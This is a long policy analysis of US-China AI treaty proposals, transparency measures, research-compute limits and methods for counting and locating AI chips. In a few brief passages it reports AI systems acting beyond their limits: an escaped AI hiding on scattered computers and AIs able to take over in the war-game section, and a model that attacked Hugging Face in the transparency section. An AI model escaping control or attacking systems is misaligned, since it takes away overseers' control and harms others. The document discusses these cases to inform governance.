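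These estimates show that the plan's own supporters expect it to fail. But they are all guesses by members of one team who had worked together for a year, so five similar answers are weaker evidence than five answers from strangers would be. The team's record is in predicting AI. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI forecasts, and the project found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace its earlier scenario assumed. Neither result is much evidence that the team can predict diplomacy, and no past agreement resembles this one closely enough to supply a base rate.

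*Plan A by AI 2040*, another LessWrong post, is more hopeful. It describes the plan as close to what "fairly competent governments would do", though whether governments will be that competent is a separate question.

### Dividing the gains

Friedman's main objection is that two governments can share a fear and still have no deal that both would accept. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

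The political scientist James Fearon set out a standard way to analyze such bargains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why countries fight when a settlement could spare both the losses of war. In his model, each side compares the proposed settlement with what it could expect to get by fighting.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose the gains from advanced AI are worth 100, both governments give the United States a 70 percent chance of winning them, and each side loses 10 by racing. The United States can expect 60 from the race and China 20. Any split that gives the United States between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than racing would.

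Now suppose each side is more confident. The United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and China thinks its own chance is 50 percent. The United States will accept no less than 70 and China no less than 40, so no deal is possible because their demands add up to 110 and there is only 100 to divide. Kokotajlo describes a similar situation, in which China believes time favors it and the United States trusts in its lead.

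Fear of the race itself would make a bargain possible again. If each government thought there was a one-in-three chance that racing would end in disaster and leave nothing to win, the United States would expect about 43 from racing and China about 23. That would leave a third of the prize to bargain over, even though both sides still overrated their chances. A large enough common danger makes many more settlements acceptable, although Friedman is right that it does not settle who gets what. The chance of a bargain therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders believe the race to be, and many of them probably now put the risk far below one in three.

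Hamamoto reports that Plan A proposes giving the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. In the project's own stories about Plans B and C, the talks fail over inspections rather than how to divide compute and robots. The United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers, and China will not sign without them.

### Promises that lose their force

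A fair split can become unacceptable later. Suppose the two governments agree on 70 for the United States and 30 for China. Five years later, Chinese companies have learned American methods, and both governments now think a race would be even. China could expect 40 from racing, so it would reject 30 and demand at least 40.

American negotiators could foresee this before they signed. Even a sincere Chinese promise to stay content with 30 would not reassure them, because no court could hold a later Chinese government to it. The United States might decide to race while it was still ahead. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Inspections do not solve it, because both countries could obey every rule until one grew strong enough to insist on new ones. Friedman makes the same point about Plan A, writing that monitoring can catch a violation but gives neither government a reason to keep accepting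 the deal as power shifts.

Plan A's provision for destroying new data centers only partly solves the commitment problem, because it covers chips but not algorithms. If the deal ended, the United States would return to its earlier stock of chips but would have lost its lead in algorithms. If Kokotajlo is right that China already steals most of those algorithms, power would shift in much the same way without a deal, so the United States would have less reason to refuse one. The commitment problem is serious if American companies keep secrets better than he assumes.

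He also argues that a deal would become stronger over time, because each year of growth would give both economies more to lose if governments started destroying data centers.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement argued that if researchers found a way to build superintelligence on very little hardware, either government could use it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government feared the technology enough to leave it alone, even if it suspected the other was using it. The commenter called this "a significantly higher bar" than the one for signing.

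### What Beijing might prefer

Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still refuse a treaty. Friedman faults the plan for suggesting that the Communist Party has not yet grasped how much AI matters and will agree once it does. He thinks the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its survival, and AI as a way to keep order at home. It might prefer weaker AI that it fully controls to stronger AI obtained through an arrangement that exposed its research and restrained its military.

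Friedman adds that Plan A requires each government to become good at what the other does well within about three years. The Chinese state can finance infrastructure and direct companies, but it has little practice with independent audits or outside limits on the Party's discretion. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but much less power to direct companies.

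The Party's wish for control also gives it a reason to sign. A government that punishes independent centers of power should be especially alarmed by an AI that nobody controls. Neither Friedman nor the plan offers direct evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, and both infer it from China's interests. Friedman's position is easier to defend because it requires only that China keep doing what it does now.

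Kokotajlo argues that chip smuggling would be an obstacle to a deal even if Beijing wanted one. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have brought in many, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. If it gave an honest count and admitted that some were missing, Washington might assume they were in a secret project. He thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and that the United States should either enforce them properly or repeal them.

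### What Washington can deliver

An American president who wanted a treaty might be unable to get one, because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can withdraw from it.

Friedman argues that winning an election does not provide the administrative apparatus to carry out the plan, and that others could obstruct it. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money, courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights, and state governments influence power supplies and construction.

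The industry would have a lot to lose from a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt treaty would impose costs on companies and financial markets. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to dislike having to publish their research, and he guessed that this requirement was the part of Plan A least likely to happen. As a fallback, he would be "very happy" with independent auditors who could check the companies' answers against low-level records.

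This account understates the federal government's power over AI companies. In a July 2026 reply to another critic, which Hamamoto summarizes, the plan's proponents pointed out that the Defense Production Act and export controls already give Washington strong powers over these companies. But using those powers in an emergency is much easier than running an inspection system for ten years, and Friedman's objection is mostly about sustaining inspections for that long.

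A politician under pressure might also choose a simpler response than a treaty. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expected candidates to promise that the government would take over the AI companies, which many voters dislike. The commenter argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues and would have no reason to seek a treaty.

### Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries

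America and China cannot carry out the plan alone, because the chip supply chain also depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the chip-making countries outside America and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". But Friedman expects Taiwan and the Netherlands, along with South Korea, Japan and the European Union, to bargain hard over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

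Recent history gives Alexander some support. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging. But the United States was asking an ally for help against China, whereas a treaty would require the same allies to accept Chinese inspectors. Taiwan would be the hardest case because Beijing claims the island as its own territory, and giving a Chinese official the right to enter a Taiwanese factory would bear directly on that dispute.

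The countries meant to host vulnerable data centers could also refuse. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers there, especially if the reason given was that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this part of the problem is especially hard, if the money is good enough.

Smaller countries may also push for a deal, because they have the most to fear from a race that someone else will win. In the project's story about Plan C, Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press the two leaders to prevent an intelligence explosion and to leave room for other countries' AI projects.

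### The case for racing

Many opponents of a treaty think slowing AI development would itself be a mistake. President Trump has said it would let China catch up. His administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that year that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

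The claim about China is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A verified agreement is meant to remove that worry. Plan A removes only part of it, because it protects the American lead in compute but gives up the lead in algorithms. That will not reassure an official who thinks algorithms matter more.

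The case for racing also assumes that the winner will control what it builds. If Kokotajlo is right that the developers would probably lose control, no country would win. This objection does not apply to people who consider superintelligence distant or impossible. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with them, says they should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, since it would require them to sacrifice a great deal to avoid a danger they do not believe in. Some also doubt the promised benefits. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that he could not see a realistic path to the plan's 50 percent growth in a single year "that isn't really science fantasy".

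### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened country would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. Each government knows this, so none should try to race ahead. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, and they think the major powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they propose that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centers far from cities.

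The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a scenario in which countries keep AI at a safe level by threatening to interfere with each other's projects.

Deterrence avoids several of the obstacles to a treaty. The Senate does not have to approve it, and no country has to trust a rival's promise, because each acts in its own interest at the time. But a government must find out, early enough to act, how close its rival is to superintelligence. A country with incomplete information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Friedman warns that Plan A's exposed data centers would tempt governments to strike first or to act on a false alarm. This objection is stronger against deterrence, because there would be no inspectors to correct a mistake.

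Deterrence also requires leaders to believe that a foreign AI could ruin their country, and skeptics say they don't believe this. Without that belief, a government wouldn't risk war over a foreign data center. Leaders who were that worried would have a strong reason to negotiate. Lifland's estimates also put Plan B, which relies on sabotage, well below Plan A.

Friedman favors narrower cooperation. He suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities, set up crisis hotlines, jointly test AI for a few catastrophic abilities, and allow limited visits to declared civilian data centers. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Plan A would be a possible but distant endpoint.

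### How quickly politics can change

Kokotajlo's main reply to the skeptics is that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in two years. His example is the Trump administration, which dismissed licensing AI models as a bad idea of President Biden's, then ordered Anthropic to stop deploying its model Claude out of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks those events would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

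The episode shows that the government can act quickly against a single American company, but not that it would accept limits on itself in a deal with China. An administration that starts to see AI as a weapon may become less willing to share it. Sudden policy changes also make a lasting treaty harder to achieve, since a later government could reverse course just as quickly.

Public opinion gives politicians some support for regulating AI. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that a majority of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. Neither poll measured support for a treaty. People can want slower development without wanting Chinese inspectors in the United States, and politicians may safely ignore a view that doesn't affect how people vote. The polls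 fit better with Richard Ngo's case for regulating at home first.

### What the war games add

The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises are the closest thing to evidence of how leaders might behave in a crisis. Most of the roughly 100 games began a few months before AI could fully automate AI research. Players had six or seven turns, covering about a year, and the organizers asked them to do what their government or company would realistically do. They usually raced, and by the end there were superintelligent AIs, which could easily have taken over if they had the wrong goals.

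Players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centers in many games, though not most, and usually too late. Three or four games ended in nearly the same position. An international group had closed most data centers and was planning a slow restart, one or both governments were running a secret project on smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was hiding on scattered computers. The organizers ran out of time before a winner emerged.

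The games are weak evidence of how real governments would behave. The players had no voters, donors or generals to answer to. Many presumably came because they already took AI risk seriously, so a shutdown would seem more natural to them than to a typical official. One participant decided whether the AIs had good or bad goals, and so partly determined how dangerous they were. Kokotajlo was also counting from memory. For these reasons, a result that occurred in four games out of 100 does not imply a 4 percent chance of it happening in reality.

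Role-play is better at revealing moves that planners had not considered. Here it revealed a problem with waiting for a shock before considering a deal, because the incident that persuaded the players was often the disaster they needed the deal to prevent.

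## The case for starting with transparency

Governments can prepare for a deal before a disaster forces one on them. Supporters of starting with transparency argue that disclosure by AI companies, a count of chips and research on verification would be worth having even if no treaty followed. They say officials cannot govern AI without information about it, a later deal will need a count of chips that gets harder to make each year, and little is lost if the alarm about AI proves false. People can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, so the coalition is broad, but its members disagree about what to do after the first steps.

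### What governments cannot see

AI companies know far more than officials about what their systems can do. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), an early version of the argument, predicts that this gap will widen until new systems surprise policymakers, who will respond with hurried, badly informed laws. The paper proposes that governments make their own measurements of AI systems, starting with small pilot projects, and track who controls the talent, data and computing power.

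Five years later, companies do not have to disclose most information about how far they have automated their own research, according to the Institute for Progress. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to reveal that its model had attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot determine whether automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that a faster trend began with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speedup as of August 2026. An official deciding whether an intelligence explosion had begun would have to choose between a company's account of itself and an outside assessment based on less information.

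Winter and Bullock add that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers, so if it waits until the danger is obvious, it will probably start too late. They also note that institutions often misjudge exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year, enough to grow ninefold in ten years.

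### A count that gets harder each year

Marsh argues that every year of delay makes a deal harder to verify, because the world contains more chips and China makes more of its own. The AI Futures Project estimates in Astral Codex Ten that governments can find 98.5 percent of AI chips. If there are 20 million chips today and the number doubles every year, the missing 1.5 percent would grow from 300,000 chips to 2.4 million in three years. The missing share would probably rise too, since Nvidia's sales records do not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. The number of missing chips matters most under a halt, because it determines how fast a secret project could advance after the open ones had stopped.

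Years of rivalry would make this harder, because each country would have reasons to hide chips as it made them, and negotiators would have worse information. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power now, much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

Preparation also affects how disruptive a deal would be. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments could verify a stop today by unplugging the chips and sending people to check by hand that they were cold. But without the inference-only equipment that Marsh wants, customers would lose their AI services until monitored data centers were running, which Kokotajlo expects would take a crash program 6 to 18 months. The Institute for Progress warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. By some optimistic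 counts, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

None of this will persuade someone who is sure there will never be a deal. That person would need another reason to support a chip registry, such as its use in catching smugglers.

### The price of a false alarm

The Institute for Progress chose its 23 recommendations to be "low-regret". Each should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks never appear. It should also not penalize more cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that is likely to be misused.

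These measures can cost little. The institute recommends that Congress give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about two megawatts of a frontier data center. If AI research never becomes fully automated, the government will still have experts who can assess the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies could also use verification technology among themselves, for example to prove that none of them trains models on dangerous virology data.

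Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the money if AI proves as important as the Industrial Revolution. This reasoning works only if the measure being funded does not hinder innovation and does no harm in the other 95 percent of cases. It is therefore a much stronger argument for a well-staffed testing office than for a cap on research or a ban on chip sales.

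The low-regret approach also reflects its supporters' doubts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. They still want the government to be able to pace AI competently, partly because they fear that a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

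### Who asks for what

The table compares the main proposals in four lists. The AI Futures Project sets out its "incremental wishlist" in the 2027 chapter of its scenario, and the entries below follow Kokotajlo's summary for 80,000 Hours. A dash means the measure is not among that list's main proposals.

| Measure | AI Futures Project wishlist | Marsh | Institute for Progress | Winter and Bullock |
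|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Required, with more detail for government auditors | Through a committee of Congress with subpoena power | Required on risks and incidents, voluntary on research data | Some public, some confidential |
| Government expertise | Agencies that can test models | The same committee, and faster hiring | A larger CAISI | Testing before release |
| Chip tracking | By intelligence agencies | Registry | Registry and intelligence agencies | — |
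| Verification research | Yes | Inference-only retrofit | Consortium, prizes and a pilot data center | — |
| Chip export controls | Enforce or repeal | Undecided | Tighten | — |
| Limit on research compute | 80/20 budget | — | Only past a risk threshold | — |

All four lists call for more disclosure and more expertise in government, and all but Marsh's include protection for whistleblowers. There is less agreement on chips and none on export controls.

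The lists also differ on what companies should disclose and to whom. The Institute for Progress would require companies to publish how they manage risks and what values they train their models to follow. It opposes a legal duty to publish data about research, such as how a company divides its computing power or how often people review an AI's work, and hopes companies will release this voluntarily. Yet this data would best show whether AI had begun to take over its own development, and a company in a close race has good reason to keep it private. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish what is harmless and report trade secrets confidentially to a federal agency.

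They also want the agency, rather than the legislature, to define which models the rules cover. They cite the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another law to change the $100 million threshold.

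Marsh's main institutional proposal is a joint select committee, a small temporary body with members from both houses of Congress. It would spend about two years investigating what the AI companies are doing, with its own expert staff and access to classified information. He prefers Congress because its members hold different views and do not all leave office when a president does.

Even security is contentious. Winter and Bullock and the Institute for Progress want stronger protection against the theft of model weights. Marsh is unsure, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". A company could more easily start an intelligence explosion in secret if nobody outside it could see its progress. The AI Futures Project's wishlist addresses the same danger by limiting how far a company's internal models can outperform those it releases. One critic who otherwise objects to Plan A praised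 that idea.

### The 80/20 compute budget

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the early reforms in his scenario are good but that nothing in them "seriously changes the picture", because the companies would still be racing. His 80/20 split of computing power between customers and research would slow the race itself.

If about half of compute now goes to research and training, as Kokotajlo guesses, the rule would cut that use by 60 percent and raise the amount available to customers by 60 percent. The cut would be deeper if the Institute for Progress is right that leading companies already use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. He estimates that progress would slow by 25 to 50 percent, which is less than the cut in research compute. That is plausible, since companies would drop their least useful experiments first, but he did not support it with a calculation.

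A limit on the share of computing power used for research still lets the amount grow as a company's total grows. If a company doubled its total computing power every year, its research compute would return to its level before the rule in about 16 months. The company would still be moving more slowly than it would have without the rule, but perhaps no more slowly than it does today.

Kokotajlo expects the rule to be easy to police. The Institute for Progress describes meters that could identify the type of work done in a building from its power use, though it considers none of the technology mature. A government could also demand records from companies in its own country and punish them for false ones, so it would need less new equipment than two rival countries checking each other.

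Deciding what counts as research would be harder. Companies use their chips for several things that fall between training a model from scratch and answering a customer's question. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and improves from the graded results, and the attempts are a form of inference. Using one model to write training data for the next is also inference, as is having an AI agent plan experiments. A power meter might not be able to distinguish any of this from serving customers.

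A company could exploit the confusion by treating its own research department as a customer. It could sell cheap access to an affiliate that does its research, or rent extra chips abroad and leave them out of the total. It could also run a free service mainly to collect training data. Regulators could close most of these gaps by classifying work by who receives the output. Anything used inside the company or its affiliates would count as research, and auditors could check the rest against outside customers' bills. Free users would remain a problem because they receive no bills. The rule would therefore require much more checking than Kokotajlo suggests. Companies would also be more tempted to cheat as AIs took over research, because more of that research would be inference.

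It would also favor companies with many customers. A developer that sold little would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle, no matter how careful its research was. Kokotajlo still thinks the idea is more feasible than people in Washington expect, and he says some researchers at AI companies are interested.

The Institute for Progress would have the government move resources in the same direction, but only if automated research crossed a preset risk threshold. The government would then use incentives to shift people and chips toward serving customers, safety research or defenses against misuse. Waiting for a threshold limits the harm from a false alarm, but officials would have to recognize the danger in time. Kokotajlo's version would begin slowing research before anyone had to make that judgment.

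### The objection from supporters of a halt

People who want a halt consider monitoring dangerous research a poor substitute for stopping it. They worry that complicated reporting rules would occupy the few legislators who care about the issue, and that politicians could then cite a disclosure law as proof that they had dealt with it.

The transparency camp's schedules give this objection some force. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at 50%. If Congress created Marsh's committee in January 2027, its two-year investigation would finish just after that date. Winter and Bullock point out that expertise takes years to build, which is a reason to begin now but also means that the expertise might arrive too late.

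Winter and Bullock reply that a ban on frontier development has "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future", so its supporters should back smaller measures while they campaign for a ban. Winter and Bullock also think a ban would be bad policy, so supporters of a halt may not want to take their advice on strategy. A better reply is that a halt would need a count of chips, trained inspectors and officials who understand what they are inspecting. This argument supports some measures more than others. A chip registry would shorten the time needed to impose a halt, but a law that only made companies publish their own safety policies would hardly change that time. The history of earlier treaties can help show whether small steps drain political will or build it.

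### Burdens on companies and the ground for control

Opponents of regulation, by contrast, complain that even these small steps go too far. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer defend "permissionless innovation", under which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise leaves AI developers alone. Winter and Bullock take the concern seriously. They think overregulating nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But they expect governments to eventually regulate any AI with major military uses, and they expect a government that doesn't understand AI to regulate it badly.

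They also consider the burden tiny. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of testing the models and writing up the results, although the largest developers already do much of it. The companies asked for changes to the rule but did not oppose the basic idea. Independent audits, which Winter and Bullock would add later, would cost more.

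The fear of government control is harder to answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls transparency and regulatory capacity good and necessary steps, but warns that a government able to monitor and control AI use in detail could abuse people's rights, especially once AI becomes part of how they live and work. Marsh admits that bringing more AI experts into government could help a president take control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups, and he worries more about company leaders acting in secret.

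Keeping officials uninformed would offer companies limited protection from government control. The Trump administration did not need a chip registry to order Anthropic to stop deploying Claude. Winter and Bullock argue that a better-informed government could respond to an emergency with milder measures, though it could also use the information to control companies more effectively.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to reassure people who fear they would need a license for a laptop. The rules would cover specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and linking hundreds of ordinary chips together is a very inefficient substitute. His description fits the rules at the start, but high-end chips get cheaper with age, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover old server hardware that hobbyists run at home. Better algorithms would also give officials a reason to lower the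 threshold.

Much therefore depends on who can change the rules. Winter and Bullock's flexible definitions would give an agency the kind of power critics fear, and they accept that this raises democratic and constitutional concerns. They would limit the agency's mandate and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could review a president's decisions about AI. The objection is weaker against disclosure, which gives officials information but no direct control, than against equipment that restricts what a data center can run.

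### Why supporters disagree about export controls

The Institute for Progress wants tighter limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, because it thinks a longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work and American diplomats more leverage. It estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. China still has access to about a tenth as much as the United States, because it can buy some chips legally, smuggle others and rent more through cloud services. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The institute estimates that the American lead is about eight months and that, in the best case, tighter controls and other measures could extend it to more than two years.

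Marsh reports that opinion within the AI Futures Project is divided. A stronger American position gives China more reason to seek a deal and the United States less. In the earlier example of a race for a prize worth 100, the United States had a 70 percent chance of winning and would accept any share above 60, while China would accept any above 20. If export controls raised the American chance to 90 percent, the American minimum would rise to 80 and the Chinese minimum would fall to zero. Both cases leave 20 points to bargain over, so the controls change the terms of a deal without making one more or less possible.

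Other effects could change the outcome. If a longer lead made racing safer, both governments would have less to gain from a deal. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to catch up anyway, tighter controls might persuade them to negotiate or convince them that the United States would never deal fairly. Marsh thinks the overall effect depends on which government is holding out, which nobody knows in advance.

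Export controls also affect the count of chips. They encourage smuggling, which Kokotajlo fears could spoil a deal. They also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would make later controls less effective.

Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, especially if the United States also allowed China to buy chips whose location can be verified. The Institute for Progress would not relax the limits on the best chips, but it also wants location checks, to catch smugglers and to allow more sales to friendly countries.

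## Can computing power be counted, and does the count still matter?

Governments could count the chips factories make and sell, the chips running in data centers, or the operations a developer uses in one training run. A chip registry would cover the hardware, while most legal thresholds apply to training runs.

### The size of a training run

The usual estimate of a run's size is a short multiplication:

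training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the formula. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish in three million seconds, or about 35 days. These figures are hypothetical but realistic in scale. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times as much as this example.

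The formula is easy to misapply because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the calculation. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters could overestimate the run's computation tenfold. Multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run gives a second estimate, which a regulator could compare with the first. Developers often publish neither set of numbers, so outsiders have to guess.

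### How many chips there are

Most public estimates of chip numbers start with company accounts. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so researchers infer the mix from remarks in its earnings reports and divide by price. Small errors in the mix or price matter, since $102.3 billion would buy 3.4 million chips at an illustrative $30,000 each, but 2.6 million at $40,000.

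Chips also differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, by that of an Nvidia H100. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion matters because chips are getting faster as well as more numerous. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom rose about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

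The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. A dash means the table gives no range for that figure.

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | about 20 | — |
| In operation worldwide | about 16 | — |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Used by Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
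| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| Used by SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40 percent of those in operation. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, search features and other companies' software. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Google alone holds about five million, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. An analysis of customs records, summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips.

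Estimates of total computing power are accurate enough to compare countries but too imprecise to detect cheating. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that an error in its ownership figures had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was larger than Epoch's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

### Building a registry

A registry would replace many of these guesses with records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models one on the control of nuclear materials. Each advanced chip would get a unique identifier and a registry entry. Governments would track each chip from owner to owner, with random audits to catch false entries. Belfield argues that this should be easier than tracking nuclear equipment. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers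 worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

A registry that listed only new chips would still become useful quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total computing power grew at that rate, chips sold before the registry opened would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. A secret project could still use the older chips, but they would matter less as newer ones were added.

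The registry's first entries would come from manufacturers' sales records. These often trace chips only as far as a company that assembles servers, so the registry would also need records from assemblers, data center owners and cloud companies. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, or could be required to find out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless cloud companies check their customers' identities, the American government cannot know how China uses compute.

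Power use and satellite images could then reveal unreported sites. AI data centers give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling machines on the roof or beside the building. They also have backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans on a site's cooling machines to estimate how much heat they can remove. It then works out how much power the computers use and divides by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

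Other sites are harder to assess. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts once mistook one type of cooling machine for another and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a correct power figure leaves the type of chip uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing power per watt improves by about a third each year, so an analyst who assumed the chips were two years older than they are would underestimate the site's computing power by a factor of about 1.8.

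The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a disagreement over how useful such images are. In 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts cannot easily determine the number of chips, their type or their power use from a photograph. The federation's study acknowledges that the images do not show the chips inside a building, but it found that images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates did not always match what companies had announced. The images are therefore most useful for checking a declaration, such as a claim that a site is still under construction.

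On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's public database of data centers covered about 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent). Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the data to compare countries but treated the Chinese figures as a minimum, because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. American intelligence agencies presumably know more, but a public count that misses about half of the total could not support a treaty without declarations from governments.

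Comparing records from different sources can show where chips have gone missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing processors went to China. Trade statistics contain a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

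A registry would also show many discrepancies with innocent explanations. According to Epoch AI's figures, by the end of 2025 companies had bought about four million more H100-equivalents than were in operation. Chips can take weeks or months to go from the manufacturer to a working data center, so many of these were probably waiting to be installed. Inspectors would need delivery dates and serial numbers to tell a delayed shipment from a diverted one.

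### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data center, but they can be deceived. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. No court had tested the allegations when BISI described them.

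A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers of cable away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

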